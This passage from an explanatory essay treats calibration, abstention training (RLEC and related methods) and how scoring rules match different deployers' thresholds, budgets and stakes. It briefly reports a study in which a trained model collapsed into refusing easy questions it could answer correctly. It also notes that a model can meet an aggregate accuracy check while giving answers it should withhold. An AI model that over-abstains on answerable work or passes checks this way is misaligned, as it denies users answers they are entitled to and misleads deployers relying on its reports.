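Suppose four of eight responses are wrong and the other four are abstentions. At a threshold of 0.5, a wrong answer gets −1 and an abstention gets 0. The mean is −0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5, so the advantages are −1 for a wrong answer and +1 for an abstention. At a threshold of 0.9, a wrong answer gets −9. The mean is −4.5 and the standard deviation is 4.5, so the advantages are the same even though the penalty is nine times as large.

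The same happens in any group with only two different rewards, whatever the proportions. If all the rewards are equal, every advantage is zero. Only groups that contain right answers, wrong answers and abstentions retain some of the threshold's effect. He and colleagues found that such groups were rare and became rarer during training. Doubling the group size to 16 didn't help.

Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) show in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* that this kind of training can end up serving a different deployer from the one the developer intended. Once a model abstains so often that a group rarely contains more than one answer, the size of the penalty stops mattering and only the answer's correctness affects training. Training then encourages answers that are right more than half the time. A developer who sets a penalty of 4.5, intending a threshold of 0.82,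 is in effect training for a deployer with a threshold of 0.5.

### RLEC's reward and its weights

RLEC, the method from He and colleagues, first stops dividing by the standard deviation. In the example, the advantages become ±0.5 at a threshold of 0.5 and ±4.5 at 0.9, so the model can learn the difference. But the penalty θ/(1 − θ) grows without limit as the threshold approaches 1, so the highest thresholds could now dominate training and make it unstable.

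RLEC therefore multiplies all the rewards by (1 − θ)^b. (The paper writes the target in the prompt as p, but here it is θ, because p is the true probability.) The rewards become

- right answer: (1 − θ)^b,
- wrong answer: −θ(1 − θ)^(b−1),
- abstention: 0.

If an answer has probability p of being right, the expected reward for giving it is

(1 − θ)^(b−1) × (p − θ).

This is positive exactly when p is above θ, so b doesn't affect the ideal decision. With b = 0, the rewards are those Wu and colleagues used. With b = 1, they are the payoffs on the scale where C + M = 1. RLEC raises b steadily from 0 to 1 during training to give a strong signal early and stability later.

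The weights follow directly. The deployer's expected payoff from an answer is p − θ, and the reward multiplies it by (1 − θ)^(b−1). If training draws target θ with density f(θ), the weight on that deployer is

w(θ) = f(θ) × (1 − θ)^(b−1).

He and colleagues set the target to 0 for a tenth of the training examples and draw it uniformly from 0 to 0.9 for the rest. The density is therefore 1 between 0 and 0.9 and zero above 0.9.

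| Stage of training | Weight at 0.20 | At 0.70 | At 0.90 | At 0.98 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start (b = 0) | 1.25 | 3.33 | 10 | 0 |
| Middle (b = 0.5) | 1.12 | 1.83 | 3.16 | 0 |
| End (b = 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Up to 0.9, the weights are proportional to those of the Brier-log hybrid at the start of training and to those of RLCR at the end. On the C + M = 1 scale, they therefore shift from favouring strict deployers towards being uniform. The clinic has no weight at any stage. The examples with a target of 0 add weight on deployers who accept every answer.

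As with scoring rules, a sufficiently flexible model should end up behaving the same way under any positive weights, but in He and colleagues' experiments the weights mattered. With b fixed at 1, the model abstained about equally often at targets of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. With b fixed at 0, it distinguished the targets early, but its abstention rate fluctuated sharply. With b fixed at 0.5, it took about 400 steps to distinguish them. Conditioning on the threshold therefore moves the weighting into the choice of training targets and reward scale.

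### How well RLEC follows its target

He et al. trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 30,000 questions and tested it on eight benchmarks. As the target rose from 0.1 to 0.9, abstention rose from about 19% to 49%, and accuracy on the answered questions rose from about 68% to 81%. A model retrained with Wu et al.'s method for comparison hardly changed its behavior with the target. So one model can learn to respond to different thresholds, and the size of He et al.'s effect is good evidence against the capacity argument.

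The accuracy is still well short of the 90% requested. A deployer with a threshold of 0.9 who used all the answers would have an average payoff of about 0.51 × (0.81 − 0.90) = −0.05 per question, and would do better not to use the model. A larger model with 30 billion parameters came much closer. Its average shortfall over ten targets was 0.1 percentage points, so it can't have missed any of them by much more than one percentage point. But that is for the pooled results, and on SimpleQA-Verified, a test of factual recall, the average shortfall was 37 percentage points.

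The paper also compares RLEC with a model trained by RLCR. An external program discards the RLCR model's answer if its stated confidence is below the target. The payoffs are averages over targets from 0 to 0.9.

| Model size and method | Average payoff | Average shortfall from target |
|---|---|---|
| 4B, stated confidence (RLCR) | 0.235 | 0.090 |
| 4B, target in prompt (RLEC) | 0.214 | 0.013 |
| 30B, stated confidence (RLCR) | 0.236 | 0.025 |
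| 30B, target in prompt (RLEC) | 0.261 | 0.001 |

The smaller RLCR model's shortfall looks like an artefact of the scoring. The paper counts accuracy as zero when a model answers nothing, so a model that met every target up to 0.8 and never stated a confidence of 0.9 would have a shortfall of 0.9/10 = 0.090. A deployer with a threshold of 0.9 loses less by getting no answers than by getting RLEC's. Payoffs are a fairer comparison, and RLCR's is higher for the small model while RLEC's is higher for the large one. Each result comes from a single training run, so neither method has a clear lead.

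### Who holds the threshold?

When a model states its confidence, the deployer sets the threshold and can change it without asking the model again. Several deployers can use the same answer, and each can calculate the payoff at any threshold from a single record of confidences and outcomes. If the confidences are too high, the deployer can correct them.

When the prompt states a target, the deployer relies on the model to apply the threshold, and each target has to be tested separately. He and colleagues sampled 1,024 responses per problem at each target to trace RLEC's behaviour in steps of 0.01. A deployer can easily check whether accuracy on answered questions reaches the target, but a model can pass that check and still give answers it should withhold. For example, if 80% of its answers have a 99% chance of being right and the other 20% have a 60% chance, overall accuracy is 91%, but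 a deployer with a threshold of 0.9 should reject that 20%. When the model abstains, there is also no answer to check, so the deployer can't tell from ordinary records how many right answers it is missing.

Training a model to abstain can also make it stop answering questions it could get right. Che and colleagues rewarded a 1.5-billion-parameter model for right answers, penalised wrong ones and gave nothing for abstaining, on a mix of questions where always answering would lose points. Within ten training steps, its median probability of answering a set of easy questions fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less. When forced to answer, it still got at least 94% of them right. Che and colleagues recommend training the model to answer every question and state a confidence, and applying a threshold for abstaining only at deployment. RLEC avoided such a collapse, perhaps partly because a tenth of its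 examples give no credit for abstaining.

The main practical advantage of putting the target in the prompt is finer control. He et al. found that their RLCR model stated confidences to only one decimal place, so deployers with thresholds of 0.72 and 0.78 would accept the same answers. RLEC's abstention rate on competition mathematics rose steadily as the target increased in steps of 0.01, even beyond the training range, up to 0.95. Neither model is precise enough for the clinic. With RLCR, it could use only answers marked 1.0, and RLEC was neither trained nor tested at 0.98. To serve the clinic through the prompt, a developer has to train on targets that high, which leaves fewer training examples for the other deployers.

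## When is a single threshold the wrong description of a deployer?

So far, nearly every deployer has compared one confidence with one threshold, then acted or held back. Real deployers often have more than two options, more kinds of outcome to consider, or too little time to act on every answer the threshold selects. Only some of these complications invalidate the weighted-sum result.

### More than two actions

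Extra actions only add thresholds, as in the earlier example of a support desk with three options. Suppose now that a deployer can accept an answer, check it or reject it. Accepting costs 1 if the answer is wrong, checking always costs 0.1, and rejecting costs 0.5 if the answer was right. If the answer is right with probability p, the expected costs are

- accept: 1 − p,
- check: 0.1,
- reject: 0.5p.

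Rejecting is cheapest when p is below 0.2, accepting is cheapest above 0.9, and checking is cheapest in between.

| Stated confidence | Action | Cost if right | Cost if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 or less | reject | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.2 to 0.9 | check | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| above 0.9 | accept | 0 | 1 |

Every cost in the table equals 0.5 times the elementary score at 0.2 plus the elementary score at 0.9. For a wrong answer with confidence 0.95, for example, the sum is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.9 = 1. If the deployer also paid a fixed fee for each answer, the total would include the same fee whatever the forecast.

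This deployer can therefore still use a Murphy diagram, by adding half the curve's height at 0.2 to its full height at 0.9. For models F and G, which rated the same four answers, this gives average losses of 0.10 and 0.05.

The cost of checking determines where the weight falls. If checking costs k, the thresholds are 2k and 1 − k, so at k = 0.01 they are 0.02 and 0.99. They get closer as k rises and meet at 2/3 when k is 1/3. Above that cost, the deployer never checks and has a single threshold of 2/3 with a weight of 1.5. A low checking cost therefore moves the same total weight towards 0 and 1, where log loss puts more of its weight than the Brier score does.

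### More than two outcomes

An answer is either correct or not, but a clinic choosing a treatment may need probabilities for three diseases, because each wrong treatment does a different amount of harm. The clinic then has to specify how bad each combination of action and outcome would be, as *Contrasting Cost-Agnostic and Cost-Sensitive Losses under Limited Model Capacity via H-consistency* (2025) points out. With ten treatments and ten diseases, it has to specify a hundred values.

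*On Loss Functions and Regret Bounds for Multi-category Classification* (Tan and Zhang, 2021) describes a deployer with several costs by its lowest expected cost, the minimum over its actions. With two outcomes, plotting this minimum against p gives straight pieces joined at corners. Each corner is a threshold, and one can separate the corners into individual threshold users, so the number of costs isn't the main obstacle to describing the deployer with thresholds.

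With three outcomes, the possible forecasts fill a triangle, and the graph above it looks like a roof with flat faces that meet along ridges. A user with only two actions has at most one ridge, which runs straight across the whole triangle. If each of three diseases has its own treatment and all wrong treatments are equally bad, the roof has three ridges that meet above the centre of the triangle, where each disease has a probability of 1/3, and stop there. No sum of two-action users can produce this shape, because their ridges never stop partway and nonnegative weights can't cancel the unwanted parts, so the three-action user is a separate building block.

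More complicated patterns of ridges give more building blocks. In *Composite Multiclass Losses*, Williamson, Vernet and Reid (2016) prove that with three or more outcomes, every proper rule that gives a perfect forecast no penalty has a building block arbitrarily close to it. A list of the building blocks would therefore be almost as complicated as a list of all the rules. For four or more outcomes, Kleinberg and colleagues also rule out any smoothly varying family with a fixed, finite number of parameters.

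One might hope to avoid the problem by judging the probability of each disease separately. Kleinberg and colleagues have a counterexample, told here with diseases and treatments. Three diseases are equally common, and two treatments have these benefits:

| | Disease 1 | Disease 2 | Disease 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment H | 3 | 6 | 5 |
| Treatment L | 5 | 3 | 0 |

The forecasts are perfectly calibrated for each disease separately. But for one patient in nine, the forecast gives disease 1 a probability of 2/3 and disease 2 a probability of 1/3, and all these patients have disease 2. The clinic chooses L for them because its expected benefit is 4.33, against 4 for H, and gets a benefit of 3 when H would have given 6. It chooses H for everyone else, as it would for all patients if it knew only the base rates. Following the forecasts therefore lowers its average benefit per patient by 1/3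 compared with ignoring them.

Log loss and the Brier score remain strictly proper when there are several outcomes, so a model that states all the true probabilities still serves every deployer. But there is no longer a curve with one threshold on its horizontal axis, or a weight function that shows which deployers a scoring rule favours. A deployer who knows the losses from each action can instead use the stated probabilities to choose an action in each test case, then average the resulting losses. This average is itself a proper score. If nobody knows the losses, a computer can still search for the bounded scoring rule under which the forecasts do worst against the base rate, and Kleinberg and colleagues prove that this search is efficient.

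### Stakes that vary from case to case

A deployer can have a single threshold but much more at stake in some cases than in others. Suppose 90% of a support desk's questions are routine, with $10 at stake, and 10% are about contracts, with $1,000 at stake. The threshold is 0.70 for both. Model X is better on the routine questions and Model Y on the contract questions.

| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
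| Elementary score, routine questions | 0.005 | 0.020 |
| Elementary score, contract questions | 0.050 | 0.010 |
| Average elementary score | 0.0095 | 0.0190 |
| Average loss per question | $5.05 | $1.18 |

X's average elementary score is half of Y's, but it costs the desk more than four times as much. Multiplying the average score by the average stakes of $109 doesn't help, as it gives $1.04 for X and $2.07 for Y. The correct formula is

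average loss = average stakes × average score + covariance of stakes and score.

The covariance between stakes and errors is large and positive for X because X performs worst where the stakes are highest. The weighted-sum argument omits this covariance because it includes the stakes in the weights and the errors in the data. No weight function can account for it, since both kinds of question have the same threshold.

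The remedy is to weight the cases as well as the thresholds. *A Practical Guide on Graphical Model Validation* draws the Murphy diagram for insurance prices with each policy weighted by its exposure, such as how long it was in force. The support desk can similarly weight each answer by the dollars involved. If the thresholds also vary, it can score each answer at that answer's own threshold.

The stakes have to be known before the outcome. Multiplying the whole penalty for a question by 100 doesn't change the best confidence to state, but multiplying only the penalty for a wrong answer changes it, as class weights in log loss do.

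Weighting by stakes also makes the result noisier. If scores vary about as much for both kinds of question, 10,000 test answers with the desk's mix of questions are only about as informative as 1,200 equally weighted ones. A developer has a harder problem because it rarely knows which questions will matter most to each deployer.

### A fixed budget

A firm with time to review only the 100 riskiest of each day's 1,000 answers can't decide about each one separately. It may review an answer with confidence 0.80 on a day of easy questions but not on a day of hard ones. If the model halved all its confidences, the firm would review the same answers.

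The order of the confidences therefore matters, and so does the number of answers the firm can review. Suppose two models rate the same 1,000 answers, of which 150 are wrong. The 100 answers the first model rates as riskiest include 60 errors, in no particular order. The second model rates only 50 answers as risky, 45 of them wrong, and gives all the others the same confidence. With 50 reviews, the firm finds about 30 errors using the first model and 45 using the second. With 100 reviews, it finds 60 using the first and about 51 using the second.

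When the number of reviews, K, is known, the natural measure is *precision at K*, the share of the K reviewed answers that are wrong. Flores and colleagues show that precision at K ranks models in the same order as both net benefit for those K cases and the share of all errors found. When K varies, as with the intensive-care beds mentioned earlier, AUC fits better.

Proper scoring rules still have a role in training, because ranking answers by their true probabilities gives the best possible order. A threshold also matters again if the budget is too large. Flores and colleagues point out that measures of this kind assume that more than K cases are worth acting on. If only 40 answers are risky enough to justify a review, the firm should stop at 40, and it needs accurate probabilities to know where to stop.

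The firm also needs accurate confidences if the stakes vary. It should then rank answers by expected harm, (1 − q) × stakes, where q is the confidence that the answer is correct. An answer with a 5% risk of error and $1,000 at stake therefore comes before one with a 50% risk and $10 at stake. Halving every confidence could change this kind of ranking.

### Deployers who choose their cut-off differently

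Even a deployer who decides about each answer separately may not use its threshold as the cut-off. *Threshold Choice Methods* (Hernández-Orallo, Flach and Ferri, 2011) defines a *threshold choice method* as the way a user turns costs into a cut-off, and shows that it can matter as much as the weights. The paper compares a naive Bayes classifier and a decision tree for users whose thresholds are spread evenly from 0 to 1. The losses are on the doubled scale, where following the stated confidence gives the Brier score.

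| How users set the cut-off | Loss, naive Bayes | Loss, decision tree | Matching measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0.5 | 0.510 | 0.375 | error rate |
| Equal to their threshold θ | 0.328 | 0.231 | Brier score |
| So that they reject a share θ of cases | 0.188 | 0.248 | AUC |

The naive Bayes model ranks cases well but gives poor probabilities, so it is the better choice for users who rely only on the ranking and the worse one for users who rely on the probabilities, even though the weights are the same in every row.

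The first row gives a second interpretation of accuracy. For someone with threshold θ, a wrong action has a loss of θ and a missed opportunity has a loss of 1 − θ. If thresholds are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and everyone keeps the default cut-off of 0.5 regardless of their own θ, both losses average one half, so all errors count the same on average.

Absolute error, which isn't a proper scoring rule, also serves a kind of deployer: one who picks a cut-off at random between 0% and 100%. These deployers act on a wrong answer with a probability equal to its confidence. They would do better if the model rounded every confidence to 0% or 100%, because the random cut-off would then no longer affect whether they act.

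A deployer who has learned a model's bias can choose the best cut-off for each threshold, which is close to what another of the methods assumes. If the support desk knows that a stated 0.80 really means 0.70, it moves its cut-off to 0.80 and loses nothing to the bias. The weights over thresholds still apply, but to the cost curve instead of the Murphy curve, so the appropriate measure is the Brier score without its miscalibration component. Most deployers are probably somewhere between the two curves, depending on how much feedback they get.

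### Can people learn a model's bias?

People can learn simple biases quickly. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) showed 200 participants a one-second animation of coloured dots, followed by an AI's judgment of which colour was more common and its confidence. Participants said whether they thought the AI was right and were immediately told the answer. The colours were equally common, so the AI's confidence was the only useful information. The AI was right half the time.

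One group had an overconfident AI, for which the best cut-off was about 75% instead of 50%. The group's accuracy rose from 55% in the first ten of 50 trials to 87% in the last ten, about the same as the 86% of a group whose AI wasn't biased. The share of the AI's wrong answers that the group accepted fell from 62% to 19%. A third group, whose AI was more often right when its confidence was *low*, reached only 69% accuracy. In this group, 44% of participants never clearly learned the pattern, compared with less than 15% in each of the other groups.

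So a model's overconfidence may mostly harm new users. But Li and Steyvers tested learning under favourable conditions, as they partly acknowledge. Feedback was immediate, half the answers were wrong, and an ideal observer could have reached 97% accuracy from the confidence alone. A clinic that wants to know whether "98%" means 98% or 95% has to learn from a handful of errors among hundreds of answers, and may not discover those errors until months later.

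### Do people act on their own thresholds?

Perfect calibration doesn't ensure that people act at the threshold their stakes imply. According to *prospect theory*, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of choice under risk, people treat small probabilities as larger than they are and large ones as smaller. In *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025) use a version of the theory's curve fitted to people in the United States. On that curve, a stated 70% feels like 60%, and 98% feels like 92%. Someone who follows this curve and means to act above 70% waits until the stated confidence reaches 82%, and someone who means to act above 98% waits until it reaches 99.7%.

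Nizri and colleagues tested this with forecasts of rain and of loan repayment. In the rain experiment, each of five groups of 30 people saw a different version of the forecasts and said how likely they were to cancel an outdoor activity. Calibration cut the model's calibration error from 0.089 to 0.008 but didn't by itself bring people's decisions into line with the forecasts. Decisions followed the forecasts most closely when the researchers also adjusted the calibrated numbers to offset the distortion. Ratings of trust were about the same for every version.

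The experiment measured how closely decisions tracked forecasts, not how well those decisions turned out, so it doesn't show that anyone chose better. The adjustment would also mislead a program with a threshold of 70%, which would act on a displayed 75% even though the true probability was about 64%. It therefore makes sense to train with a proper scoring rule, give programs the unadjusted confidence, and adjust only what people see.

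People also know things that the model doesn't. Suppose a support desk sends only answers that are at least 70% likely to be right, and its model is right on 90% of the answers it marks 0.90. An employee agrees with 80% of these answers, and 98% of those are right. Only 58% of the answers the employee disputes are right. The model's confidence is calibrated, but the desk should still hold back every disputed answer, since 58% is below its threshold.

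*AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result from trivia tournaments with 23 experienced players and 16 AI agents. On some questions, a team gave its own answer, saw two agents' answers with their confidences and explanations, and then chose a final answer. When people and AI disagreed, choosing an answer by the AI's confidence was hardly better than chance. In one case, one agent gave the wrong chemical element with 93% confidence while the other gave the right one with 87%.

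The teams mostly handled suggestions well. They missed 3.9% of their opportunities to adopt a correct suggestion, and wrong suggestions misled them 1.7% of the time. But when one agent agreed with a team's wrong answer (false confirmation), the team missed 64.5% of its opportunities to adopt a correct one.

On other questions, the agents could answer on their own, and a team could only mute an agent for the rest of the game. Eight of the nine teams gained points by muting, but 73% of the muting decisions came later than they should have. These teams applied a cut-off to each agent's record instead of to each answer.

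For users with knowledge of their own, an evaluator can apply the elementary score separately to the answers they dispute. A more direct measure is the change in payoff between the user's first answer and the final one, which can be calculated with Gor and colleagues' design. Unlike any score of the confidence, this measure also captures the benefit when the user and the AI are both wrong at first but the user then finds the right answer. In the study, teams did so in 5.5% of the cases where both were initially wrong.
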